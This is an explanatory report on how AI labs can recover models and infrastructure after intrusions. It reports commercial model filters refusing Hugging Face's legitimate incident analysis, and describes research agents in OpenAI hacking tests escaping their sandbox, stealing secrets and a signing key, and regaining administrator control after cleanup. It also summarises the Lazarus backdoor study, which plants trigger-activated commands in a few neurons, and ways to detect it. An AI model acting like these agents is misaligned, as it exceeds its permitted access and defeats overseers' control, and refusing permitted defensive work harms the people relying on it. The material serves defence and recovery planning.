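Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists the steps the company had taken by Thursday 16 July, without dating each one. It had closed the weaknesses in its dataset processing, removed the agents from the affected clusters and rebuilt the compromised machines. It had replaced the credentials it knew the agents had reached and begun to replace others as a precaution. It had checked its container images and published packages, and reported the incident to law enforcement. The company advised users to replace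 their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

Lee reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images because replacing a machine was quicker than proving it was clean. The agents had left pieces of test code on the machines, and staff couldn't tell these from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. The logs also contained long passages of the agents' commentary on their own work, some of it wrong.

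The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which Lee co-wrote, lists "immutable infrastructure" among the methods that worked. The term usually means that staff replace servers from a standard image and never repair them in place. It is unrelated to immutable storage.

A lab could treat its servers this way but not its checkpoints. It can build any number of identical servers from a standard image, but it has to compare a suspect checkpoint with an earlier copy or replace it with one. If the lab has no earlier copy, it has to either use a file it doesn't trust or train again.

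### Why OpenAI had to rebuild twice

OpenAI's recovery took longer because its first attempt failed. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to a test of hacking skill, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the package server made it unavailable. The next day, responders found an unauthorised account and signs that somebody had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline, kept its storage for investigation and cancelled the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server went into service at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server went into service.

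The responders had blocked the flaw they knew about, but the same software had other flaws that nobody had discovered yet. They also put the server back to work with the same kind of agents that had broken into it, whereas a company that rebuilds after an ordinary ransomware attack doesn't give the attackers access again.

The second failure was in the cleanup. On 13 July, agents stole the key that the package server used to sign its login tokens. On 19 July, agents running a different model found signing-key material and the code for using it in a readable part of the server's cache, where earlier agents had left them. They used these to make themselves administrators again, without needing a hidden program on the server. Only replacing the key would have shut them out, as with a stolen Active Directory key.

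An alert about unusual use of identities came at 12:03 UTC that day. The agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. Early on 20 July, the responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages.

This time OpenAI went much further. It reinstalled the machines it knew were compromised and began fully rebuilding the cluster, the Kubernetes environment, the database and the storage systems. It initially blocked outgoing network traffic from the research sandboxes and later removed the package server from that environment. OpenAI gives no end date for the rebuild. Any lab that has to rebuild without its package server needs another trusted source of packages to reinstall its training and serving software.

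OpenAI also learned of its part in the Hugging Face intrusion during this work. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, a detail Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. This is the only direct evidence from outside Hugging Face that it had replaced at least some of the right credentials.

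### Replacing credentials by the hundred

Rotating a credential means replacing it. Staff create a new password, token or key, install it in every program that uses the old one, and then cancel the old one. If they cancel the old one too early, the programs stop. If they install the new one while the intruder still controls the machine, the intruder can read it too.

trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* reports that a single stored object in one of Hugging Face's clusters held 136 keys. The agents also found a signing key at Hugging Face and used it to make valid tokens, so replacing only the tokens would not have been enough.

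Hugging Face also had to find out which credentials the agents had taken. The agents had compressed and scrambled the data they sent, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen credentials. Staff found the rest after working out how to decode the traffic. Replacing only the credentials found in the first search would have left three-quarters of the stolen ones valid, which is a good argument for replacing everything the intruder could have read, even though that takes far more work.

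OpenAI doesn't say whether it replaced all 956 secrets. SC Media reports in its summary that the activity at OpenAI required credential rotation, but gives no number. If an engineer needed ten minutes to replace each secret, all 956 would take about 159 hours, or four working weeks. Software can do it much faster if the lab has a record of what each secret is for and which programs use it. Without a record, the quickest way to find out is often to cancel the secret and see which programs stop working.

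Encryption keys need more care than passwords, because deleting a stolen key before re-encrypting the data with a new one locks out the owner too. A tired team that treats all the secrets on a list alike could make its own archive unreadable.

Rotation is also more frequent than a single incident suggests. SC Media reports that OpenAI replaced certificates after a separate attack earlier in 2026, in which self-spreading malware infected two employees' devices and stole a small number of credentials.

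Hugging Face couldn't finish replacing the tokens alone, because users keep them in their own programs. It recommended that users replace their tokens, probably because cancelling every token at once would have stopped many automated jobs. The 14 user tokens that the agents found were in a public dataset on the hub, where anyone else could have found them.

### What "no evidence of tampering" can establish

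Hugging Face disclosed that it had found "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are applications that run on the hub). It reported a stronger finding for its container images and published packages, which it "verified clean".

For the images and packages, staff compared each file's digest, a hash calculated from its contents, with the expected digest. A match is strong evidence that nobody has changed the file since Hugging Face built it, as long as the agents couldn't also change the list of expected digests. But it doesn't show that the source code was sound before the build. Hugging Face therefore reviewed the code too and, according to noze, found no unauthorised changes or branches.

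OpenAI, however, reports that agents did modify a private repository and open a draft change, and that the branch was gone before anyone merged it. Both accounts can be correct if Hugging Face's reviewers were looking for changes that remained in the code or reached users. Dubach makes the general point in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of an unauthorised package doesn't mean the agents had no write access.

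The finding on public models is weaker than the one on packages. It means that staff looked for signs of tampering and saw none, so its value depends on whether they looked where tampering would have left a trace. If an intruder uses a stolen user token to upload a new version of a model, the change appears in the model's history but looks like the owner's work. If an intruder changes the file directly in storage, the history may not show it.

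The agents forged tokens that let them read from Hugging Face's internal file storage, which is how they obtained the user's 731 MB file. People who download models from the hub would most like to know whether the same signing key could also have produced a token for writing, but neither OpenAI's report nor noze's summary explains this.

There is no positive reason to think that the agents altered a model. They were looking for test answers, and changing somebody's weights would not have helped them. A criminal or a spy might have had different aims, and Hugging Face would then have needed more than an absence of evidence to rule out tampering. Hugging Face said only that it had found no such evidence, but retellings tend to drop that qualification. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, for example, states flatly that nobody had tampered with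 public models.

To prove that its files had not been altered, the hub would need a list of their hashes made before the campaign began on 9 July and kept where its own administrators could not change it. The hub could not create this list after the event. Staff would then have to read every file again and recalculate its hash, since an intruder who can change a file may also be able to change the hash recorded in the hub's database. If the hub held 20 PB of models and could read 100 GB per second, this would take about 56 hours, and the computing would be affordable.

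Some files would differ only because people often upload new versions. To distinguish these from tampered files, the hub would have to ask the owners or check the owners' signatures, made with keys the hub doesn't hold. Popular models have some protection anyway, since thousands of people have earlier copies and can compare them. For an obscure model, the hub's copy may be the only one apart from the author's, if the author kept one.

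A lab's archive is an easier case than a public hub because it has far fewer files, only a few people and programs should be able to write to it, and finished checkpoints should never change. A lab could record a hash for each file when it saves a checkpoint and store the list of hashes elsewhere the same day. The next section covers what a lab can do without such a list.

### Commercial models that would not analyse the attack

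Hugging Face had to examine a record of more than 17,000 actions. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later count of about 17,600, sorted into some 6,280 groups. Reading the record by hand would have taken days, so staff used language models.

They first tried frontier models through commercial services. They had to submit large quantities of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The filters couldn't distinguish a company investigating an attack from somebody preparing one. According to noze, Hugging Face identified the models in its timeline as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable.

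Hugging Face then installed GLM-5.2 on its own machines. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which means anyone can download its weights and run it without the developer's permission. Staff used it to decode the agents' messages, list the credentials involved and reconstruct the order of events. They report that this took hours instead of the usual days. The attack data, including the credentials, did not have to leave the company.

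Hugging Face was unusually well placed to make this switch because it had GPUs, staff who install models as their job, and ready access to the weights. Another company might well try to download an open-weight model from Hugging Face during an incident, which could have been a problem in the week when Hugging Face itself was under attack.

Lee advises choosing and testing an open-weight model beforehand. He doesn't think a procedure for asking a provider to lift its restrictions is enough. OpenAI (2026) has since made such an arrangement with Hugging Face, announcing in its public statement on the incident that it had admitted the company to a programme that gives approved defenders access to its models for security work. This access is useful, but it depends on the provider's service and on the victim's ability to log in, and it means sending stolen credentials to a third party.

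A frontier lab could use its own models without the filters, but it would need a working cluster to run them on and might have to restore the models first. In this case, it would also have had to decide whether to trust a close relative of the attacking model to interpret the attack. A lab would do better to keep a tested copy of another developer's open-weight model in its isolated recovery environment, with the software and GPUs needed to run it. The model should fit on a few machines, because the large cluster may not be available.

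The evidence for the refusals comes only from Hugging Face, and nobody has published the blocked requests. How often other investigators meet the same problem is unknown. But a lab can submit logs from an old incident to the service it plans to use and find out in an afternoon whether the service refuses to analyze them.

### Finding every copy of a model

OpenAI also had to withdraw the unreleased research model behind most of the intrusion. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all jobs using that family of models and locked its weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped training and running the model and everything derived from it (a later section covers the wider pauses that followed). On 29 July, it shut down another checkpoint of the same family that had been receiving little traffic.

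OpenAI doesn't explain how staff missed this checkpoint when its systems were working and it had good reason to search carefully. A lab that had lost its checkpoint registry would find the same search much harder, whether it wanted to shut a model down or find a surviving copy. The registry is most useful for this search if it also records where each checkpoint is running and which other models the lab has made from it.

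OpenAI then moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, began encrypting them under new keys, and removed the copies it could find from their original locations. This makes theft and misuse less likely, but it also leaves fewer copies and makes them dependent on keys that are only days old. Before deleting the originals, a lab should load the restricted copy to make sure it is complete, and store the new key in a second place. OpenAI hasn't reported losing any checkpoints during the move.

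### What the same access could have destroyed

At OpenAI, the agents created load balancers, which direct internet traffic to servers, in the company's cloud environment. The agents could therefore change cloud resources as well as read from them. As administrators of the Kubernetes cluster, they could in principle have stopped or deleted anything running on it.

It is unclear whether the agents could have reached the archive. OpenAI doesn't say whether any of the 956 secrets gave access to stored weights, or whether its checkpoints could be changed from the affected cluster. The agents also had tokens for the service that manages cloud identities and permissions. OpenAI reports that the agents tested what these tokens allowed, but doesn't say what they found.

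The accounts differ on how much access the agents had at Hugging Face. OpenAI says their administrator access to one cluster was limited to listing its contents, although they created containers in others. trackr.live quotes Hugging Face as saying that the agents had full administrator rights on two clusters. Full rights would normally allow deletion, but no report describes the agents using them to delete anything, or links these clusters to the storage of public models.

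The agents caused one loss of service by accident, when they overloaded OpenAI's package server on 4 July. They would have had most of an afternoon to destroy data on 19 July if they had tried, while the automated deletions in the Azure case of September took about seven minutes. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. That limit would have been a great improvement in July, but it is still more than four times as long as the September deletions took.

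## Altered checkpoints: how to tell whether a restored model is the original

An intruder who can write to an archive may change a checkpoint instead of deleting it. A lab will discover that a checkpoint is missing when someone tries to load it, but the lab could put an altered one back into service without ever noticing. Engineers can't read weights the way they read program code. Google (2025) describes models as "an uninspectable collection of weights".

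In *AI Integrity*, a report on secret changes to AI models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely. They expect criminals, including ransomware groups, to earn more from theft or ordinary ransomware than from altering models. In the real attack they cite, a researcher planted text in public code that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for training. The researcher did not need access to stored weights. The best evidence of what an intruder could do to an archive comes from an experiment.

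### The Lazarus experiment

*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Lazarus for hiding a command in a finished model. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, assume the attacker can edit the weights before the model goes into service, as an employee with write access could, but can't control the software around the model. The model works as an agent, writing commands that the surrounding software runs.

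An altered model behaves normally until a trigger, a word or phrase chosen by the attacker, appears in a user's request or a program's output. The model then writes the attacker's command. A command of a few words can download and run a longer program, which gives the attacker whatever access the model has as an agent.

Each layer of a model contains thousands of small units called neurons, and some contribute almost nothing to ordinary answers. Lazarus rewrites a few of these dormant neurons near the end of the model, about one for each word fragment of the command. Zeng and colleagues changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, the smallest model they tested. If each neuron has about 12,000 weights, which is typical for a model this size, they changed roughly one in 100,000 of the model's weights, which an intruder could do without a training cluster.

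After a trigger, Nemotron produced the hidden command in 98.8 per cent of test sessions when the researchers had prepared the edit with only 23 examples, and in 99.7 per cent when they had used 2,405. The attack was less reliable on the larger Qwen3.6-27B, with rates of 51 per cent and 83.7 per cent. The method also worked on Gemma-4-31B-IT, and the paper's summary calls the two larger models "equally vulnerable" despite the lower rates for Qwen. None of the altered models produced the full command in a test session without the trigger.

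The researchers measured these rates on recorded sessions by checking whether the model would predict the command word by word, without letting triggered agents act freely. The command also has to match the format that the surrounding software expects. A single edit meant to work with several agent programs succeeded 26 to 75 per cent of the time, and 40 per cent of the time with a program whose format the researchers had left out when preparing the edit. An outsider who doesn't know which software a lab uses might therefore do worse than an insider.

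Ordinary benchmarks would probably not have exposed the change. Zeng and colleagues ran two altered versions of Qwen, one for each kind of trigger, on tests without the trigger:

| Test | Original | Trigger in the request | Trigger in later text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 61.7% | 57.5% | 60.4% |
| AIME 2026 | 65.8% | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (computer tasks) | 46.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

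The largest apparent drop is on Terminal-Bench, from 41 to 37 solved tasks out of 88, with one attempt at each task. Two runs of the same unaltered model could easily differ by that much.

The experiment weakens one judgement in *AI Integrity*, which appeared five months earlier. Banerjee and Aarne treat direct edits to weights as a lesser threat because they leave clear traces, such as large numbers of zeros or a sudden rise in the model's error compared with the lab's records. Crude damage does leave such traces, but Lazarus leaves ordinary predictions almost unchanged, so the model's error would hardly rise.

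### Searching the weights for an edit

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether anyone could find the edits without a clean copy for comparison, using 114 altered models and 103 unaltered public ones. Two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, examined every model separately, with a limit of two hours each. The researchers also built a statistical detector from five measurements of the neurons' weights and tested it on 66 of the models.

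| Detector | Altered models flagged | Unaltered models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56% | 2% |
| Statistical detector | 91% | 10% |

Astra gave no verdict on the others, so it never classified a model as clean. Opus correctly classified 96 of the 103 unaltered models as clean, but it also misclassified 47 of the altered models as clean.

The statistical detector would be useful for checking a single suspect model. In an archive of 300 checkpoints with one altered, however, it would flag about 29 unaltered ones at the rate in the table. Checkpoints from one training run resemble one another, so in practice it might flag nearly all of them or none. The altered models in the test were also all made with the same method, from three original models. An intruder who used another method, or who had read the paper, might well escape detection.

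A trusted copy makes edited weights much easier to find, even if it comes from an earlier stage of training. Zeng and colleagues note that further training changes most weights slightly, while an edit like theirs changes a few by a lot. Training a suspect model further is not a safe remedy. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that hidden behaviour could survive additional safety training, though that behaviour had come from training and not from a direct edit.

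### Hashing, signing and checking a checkpoint

A lab can detect any change to a finished checkpoint if it prepares a signed manifest in advance. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes a free tool for this, which supports models of any format and size, according to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format of the tool's signatures.

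The process starts with a hash of each file. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a code of 64 characters. Changing one weight produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code. A single processor core hashing 1 GB per second would need almost four hours for a full checkpoint of 14 TB, but 100 servers that each hash their own part would finish in under three minutes. The servers should hash the files before sending them to storage, because an intruder in the storage system could otherwise alter a file before anyone hashes it.

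The software then lists the path and hash of every file in a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. The list should include the settings, the tokenizer (which splits text into word fragments) and the checkpoint's global metadata file. An intruder who could edit the metadata file might rearrange the weights without changing their values. For 3,000 files, the manifest is a few hundred kilobytes.

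Next, the lab signs the manifest with a private key. The signature covers the whole list, so an intruder can't alter a file and update its hash to match without invalidating the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. OpenSSF's tool puts the signature in a separate file, so the lab doesn't have to modify or repackage a large checkpoint.

The tool accepts several kinds of keys, and the choice affects recovery. With Sigstore, a free signing service, the signer logs in to an existing account instead of keeping a long-term key. This is convenient for publishing a model, but if the account belongs to the lab's identity system, an intruder who takes over that system can sign as an employee. A key in a hardware device that staff connect only for signing is safer. Because connecting it every half hour during a training run would be inconvenient, the lab could sign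 routine checkpoints automatically with a less sensitive key, and use the offline key once a day and for every release.

The lab also needs a dated record of each manifest outside its main systems, such as in a separate cloud account under a lock that nobody can remove, or with another organisation. Manifests are small enough to lock for ten years, and a manifest's hash fits on one line of a printed page. Hugging Face would have needed such a record to rule out tampering.

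To restore a checkpoint, an engineer copies it to a clean machine in the isolated recovery environment, recalculates the hashes, checks the signature and compares the manifest with the dated record. She should do this before loading the model, because some model files contain program code, as Google points out, and loading such a file can run the code. She should then load the copy she checked rather than fetch the file from the archive again, because an intruder could have changed the archived file in the meantime.

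A valid signature shows that the lab signed the files, but they could still be the wrong files. An intruder could replace the released model with an earlier checkpoint, from before its safety training, that the lab had also signed. The check therefore has to specify both the signer and the checkpoint. In the examples in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the user names the expected signer. To specify the checkpoint, the lab needs a signed approval that gives the hash of the approved manifest. The 2025 specification allows for extra information of this kind but did not yet support it. OpenSSF notes that one team often trains a model and another deploys it, so the engineer restoring it may never have seen the original.

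Labs often convert weights to a more compact format before serving them. The converted files have different hashes, so they need their own manifest, which should name the original. In a draft for an internet standard, Sharif proposes signing both versions. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly checking deployed models against reference hashes, ideally through a channel protected by hardware.

### How an altered model can pass the check

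A thief with the lab's signing key can alter a checkpoint, write a new manifest and sign it. This is a realistic risk, since the agents at OpenAI stole a signing key. The dated record would reveal the forgery because it would contain an older manifest for the same checkpoint. The record also helps once the lab stops trusting the stolen key, because the lab can then rely only on signatures it can prove it made before the theft.

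Signing a checkpoint doesn't help if someone altered it beforehand, because the lab then certifies the altered version and every later check succeeds. Zeng and colleagues state that a signature shows who signed a file and whether it has changed since, but not whether it is safe. An attacker can also plant hidden behaviour through the training data, in which case all the model's hashes would be correct. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to do this in models of up to 13 billion weights.

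An intruder could also alter the checking program so that it reports success for every file, or replace the lab's public key with their own. If the lab builds its recovery machines from the same software images as its other machines, it may install the altered program on them. The lab should therefore keep the checking program and the public key on offline media. SHA-256 is a public standard, so an engineer can also recalculate a few hashes with unrelated software and compare the results.

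### Finding a clean copy after 122 days

A lab can use a manifest to prove that a checkpoint has changed, but it needs a copy from before the change to restore the original. That copy may need to be months old, because attackers in the espionage cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025 went undetected for a median of 122 days, far longer than in ransomware cases.

Suppose an intruder enters a lab on 1 March, alters its released model on 10 April, and goes unnoticed until 1 July. The archive copies the lab's model storage every night and locks each copy for 30 days before deleting it. On 1 July, the oldest copy dates from 1 June, so every copy contains the altered model. Because the copies all match, an engineer without a manifest might conclude that the model is unaltered.

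If the lab signed a manifest when it finished the model in February, it can tell from the manifest that all its copies are wrong. It can then look for the original elsewhere, perhaps on a serving machine that nobody has updated since March, at a cloud company that also offers the model, or on a researcher's disk. Any copy that matches the manifest is the original, no matter where it was stored or when it was made.

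The lab could have avoided this search by locking the February original for several years. Full checkpoints of twenty released models, at 14 TB each, take up 280 TB, which is less space than 30 nightly copies of one checkpoint.

A model still in training is harder to protect because it keeps changing. The table compares the cost of storing a 14 TB checkpoint every night with the dwell times in Mandiant's 2025 investigations. Those investigations cover all kinds of intrusions, so the shares for espionage alone would be higher.

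| How long the lab keeps each copy | Storage | Intrusions that lasted longer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 420 TB | 38% |
| 6 months | 2.5 PB | 12% |
| 1 year | 5.1 PB | 6% |

The lab doesn't need to keep every nightly copy for that long. If it keeps nightly copies for 30 days, weekly ones for the rest of the first six months and monthly ones until the end of the second year, it will have about 70 copies, or just under 1 PB. After a 122-day intrusion, it would lose at most about a week of training beyond those 122 days.

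The lab may not have to discard all 122 days of work. The intruder was in the network from 1 March but may not have reached the training servers until June, or at all. If the manifests for April's checkpoints are in the dated record, a match between the files and their manifests proves that nobody has altered those files since April. The lab would have to check the logs to find out whether the intruder had already interfered with the training by then.

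### Intrusions that outlast the logs

Many companies delete their logs too soon to answer that question. BRICKSTORM is a backdoor that suspected Chinese spies installed at American technology companies, law firms and other businesses. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruders remained undetected for 393 days on average. Mandiant says that many organisations keep logs for only 90 days to save money. Such an organisation would have no logs from the first 303 days of an average intrusion.

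Even logs that go back 360 days would miss the first 33, which are likely to include the break-in. Yoder and colleagues often couldn't establish how the intruders had got in, because the evidence had expired. A lab in this position can't tell which checkpoint was the last one saved before the intrusion, so it has to guess or go back much further than necessary.

Old backups can preserve some of the evidence that intruders delete. In several cases, the intruders had removed the BRICKSTORM malware from the machines, and investigators found it only in backup images. A lab therefore has a reason to keep some old copies of its servers as well as its checkpoints, even if it would never restore from them.

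At one company, the intruders repeatedly accessed the server that stored its passwords, apparently to extract all of them. A signing key kept on such a server could no longer be trusted. At another, they installed a new copy of BRICKSTORM after the investigation had begun, with a timer that kept it silent until a date months later. A lab that saw no suspicious activity on its rebuilt systems for a few weeks could therefore wrongly conclude that the intruders had gone. Yoder and colleagues describe the theft of e-mail and code but do not report any altered data.

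Keeping every log for years is expensive, but records of who wrote which file to the archive are small enough to keep for as long as the checkpoints themselves. If each entry takes up 500 bytes, the entries for 900,000 files add up to 450 MB. A lab could store them on a system that the archive's administrators can't change.

### Keeping a record of the training itself

A manifest covers a checkpoint only from the time the lab saves it. To cover what happened before that, Banerjee and Aarne propose storing a snapshot at every training step. Each snapshot could include the weights before and after the update, the gradients, the optimizer state, the settings, the measured error, the random seeds and the batch of training data. An investigator could then follow a model's development step by step and look for a change that training doesn't explain.

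They expect this to create "major storage bottlenecks", and the arithmetic supports this. At 20 seconds per step, the pace Meta reported for its 100,000-GPU cluster, a run takes 4,320 steps a day. Saving a 14 TB checkpoint at each step would require about 60 PB a day, enough to fill the 240 PB storage system Meta used for Llama 3 in four days. The cluster would also have to write 700 GB per second continuously.

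A lab can save the settings, seeds and error measurements for every training step because they take up very little space. The data record is also small if it only lists which part of a locked dataset the job used. Checkpoints are large, so the lab can save them much less often. With these records and one locked checkpoint a day, the lab has what it needs to repeat a given day of training.

If a lab trusts Monday's checkpoint but suspects Tuesday's, it could in principle test for tampering by repeating the training from Monday's checkpoint with the same data and settings, then comparing the result's hash with Tuesday's. But the hashes may differ even without tampering, because training large models is not exactly repeatable. Computers round the result of each addition, so the total depends slightly on the order in which the GPUs add the numbers. This order can vary from run to run, and it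 also changes when a job restarts on a different number of GPUs. The small differences then grow over thousands of steps.

The repeated checkpoint would therefore have different hashes from the original even if nobody had tampered with the original, and Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that auditors may struggle to rule out tampering. They call for research into training that gives the same result every time. Until then, an engineer could compare the two checkpoints and look for a few neurons that differ far more than the rest. An edit like Lazarus should produce this pattern, but Zeng and colleagues did not test this comparison.

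A lab that only wants its model back may find the repeated run more useful than the comparison. The run takes a day of computing and produces a replacement for Tuesday's checkpoint from weights and data that the lab trusts. Because the replacement is a slightly different model, it needs a new manifest and new safety evaluations.

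## Security levels and preservation pledges: theft against loss

An archive that can outlast a long intrusion may hold about 70 full checkpoints of one model, and a thief needs only one. Each extra copy makes the model harder for an intruder to destroy but also gives a thief another place to steal it from.

### How the number of copies changes both risks

Suppose that in any year an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of destroying a given copy of a model and a 2 per cent chance of stealing it, and that the copies are fully separate, each with its own logins and keys. With n copies, the chance of losing all of them in a year is 0.1ⁿ, and the chance that a thief gets at least one is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

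| Separate copies | Chance of losing them all | Chance that a thief gets one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 9.6% |

The 10 and 2 per cent are invented, but other small numbers give a similar pattern. The second copy removes most of the risk of loss and the fifth removes almost none of it, while each extra copy adds about the same risk of theft.

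The best number of copies therefore depends on how bad a theft would be compared with a loss. In this example, two copies give the lowest total risk if theft and loss are equally bad. The lab should keep only one copy if a theft is more than about five times as bad as a loss, and three if a loss is ten times as bad as a theft.

This table doesn't apply to copies that share a login. Adding such a copy hardly lowers the risk of loss but gives a thief another place to steal from, so it can leave the lab worse off.

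### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), is the usual reference on protecting weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts for it, many of them from AI companies. The report describes 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers a lab should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

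| Level | Attackers it should stop | Where the weights may be |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Mostly with an ordinary cloud provider |
| SL2 | Professionals who attack whoever is easy to attack | Only on servers; the lab prevents or hunts down stray copies |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | In a few centrally managed places |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | In physically separate systems with a hardware limit on outgoing data |
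| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | In an isolated network or special tamper-proof hardware |

SL3 is meant to defend against groups like those behind the ransomware cases. At this level a lab may keep separate copies for training, research and serving, but researchers can't make their own. Each additional full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security. RAND would let 20 people make copies, 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 100 run their own code on the weights through a connection that limits how much data comes out. The experts disagreed sharply about such numbers. Some thought weights could never be secure unless a lab limited access to a few dozen people, while others thought such a strict limit was unnecessary or unworkable.

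RAND treats backups mainly as a weakness. A thief may find a backup that the security team doesn't know about, a checkpoint left over from training, or a temporary copy that a researcher forgot to delete. RAND's examples include Uber, where attackers got user data from backups in a less secure environment than the main systems. RAND warns that one badly protected copy can undo otherwise thorough security.

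RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. It cites Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. The leaks came from copies that Meta had given to outside researchers and Mistral had given to an early customer. Neither model is now at risk of being lost. OpenAI and Hugging Face listed stolen credentials, code and test material after the intrusions of July 2026, but no stolen weights.

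### What the levels do for recovery

RAND's security levels cover only theft and leave the integrity and availability of models to other work, so a lab could reach a high level and still be unable to restore anything. SL1 does include "backup and recovery tools", but their stated purpose is to let staff quickly remove compromised devices and accounts. No level specifies a minimum number of copies, a restore test or a target recovery time.

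Some of the measures would also protect against deletion. At SL3, security personnel must review a sensitive action before staff can carry it out. If the lab applies this rule to deleting checkpoints, and the storage system enforces it, an intruder could not wipe the archive in seven minutes. RAND limits how many people may copy the weights, but it sets no separate limit on how many may delete them.

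SL3 also requires a lab to keep a clean, read-only reference copy of all software that protects the weights, and staff to compare it regularly with the software in use. RAND notes that a lab could extend this method to its other systems. That would help with the altered software images that let intruders return in some of Mandiant's cases.

Other measures make a restore harder. RAND suggests limiting an SL4 system's outgoing data to about 5 per cent of the weights' size per year. At that rate, sending one copy to a second site would take 20 years. The limit is meant to prevent theft, but it also prevents engineers from sending the weights over the network to a site that has lost everything. The lab would need an approved way to carry the files there physically, and would have to plan it before the attack.

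At SL5, no more than 50 GB may leave the isolated network each month. At that rate, the weights of a trillion-weight model (2 TB) would take 40 months to transfer out. RAND makes an exception for weights inside tamper-proof hardware, but knew of no such hardware for large models when it published. SL5 also forbids any system for retrieving a lost key, so a lab that loses the key cannot recover the model.

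The conflict is sharpest over emergency access. Companies that lost their identity systems needed a login that worked without them. RAND is particularly worried about such "break glass" access, because it bypasses several defences at once and may give access to every encryption key. Both concerns are justified, and a lab can partly reconcile them by requiring several people for an emergency login and raising an alarm whenever anyone uses it.

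Most of the problems with SL4 and SL5 have yet to arise. In an undated talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimates that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. She stresses that this is her own estimate and that the labs don't publish their levels.

### How a thief could use a backup

Later research has mostly continued RAND's work on theft. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) consider an intruder on a serving machine who hides pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers. Their defence repeats the model's calculations on a separate server, using the same random seed, and looks for words the model was unlikely to have chosen. In a test on a model with 30 billion weights, it slowed this kind of theft by a factor of more than 200.

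Rinberg and colleagues mention stealing backups as another way to steal the weights, and checking the model's answers does not prevent this. Backup systems routinely move terabytes between machines, so a large transfer may look normal. If the backup has weaker protection than the serving machines, a thief can take the encrypted files from it and then needs only the key. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes, which is too small for any limit on outgoing data to stop, and a person could copy it onto paper.

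The thief can also take the encrypted files now and get the key a year later. Replacing the key in the meantime protects the lab's own copies, but the old key still opens the stolen one. An old archive key therefore remains dangerous as long as the model is worth stealing. An intruder can collect many keys at once, as shown by the agents that read 956 of OpenAI's secrets in a single day.

File size protects model weights from theft less than it seems to, because a thief can compress them. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, compressed a small open model to a sixteenth of its size, then repaired most of the damage with a little further training. They think larger models may compress even better, though their main tests used models of 1.5 and 7 billion weights. If a trillion-weight model could be compressed as much, a thief would have to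 move 125 GB. To resume training from a full checkpoint, the lab needs 14 TB, more than 100 times as much.

A thief can also accept a slightly damaged model. A lab that restores a released model wants exactly the one it evaluated.

### Newer security work still says little about restoring

RAND has since extended its levels from weights to what it calls algorithmic insights, the methods that make models better or cheaper to train. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, note that a lab can put its weights on a few guarded servers but can't do the same with knowledge, which is in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. They mainly recommend dividing the knowledge so that few people know all of it.

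A checkpoint registry probably contains many of these insights, so the lab has a good reason to restrict it. But if only three people can read and understand the registry, recovery depends on reaching one of them during an attack. Dividing the knowledge is safer if the lab also keeps a complete set of restore instructions, encrypted and separate from its everyday systems.

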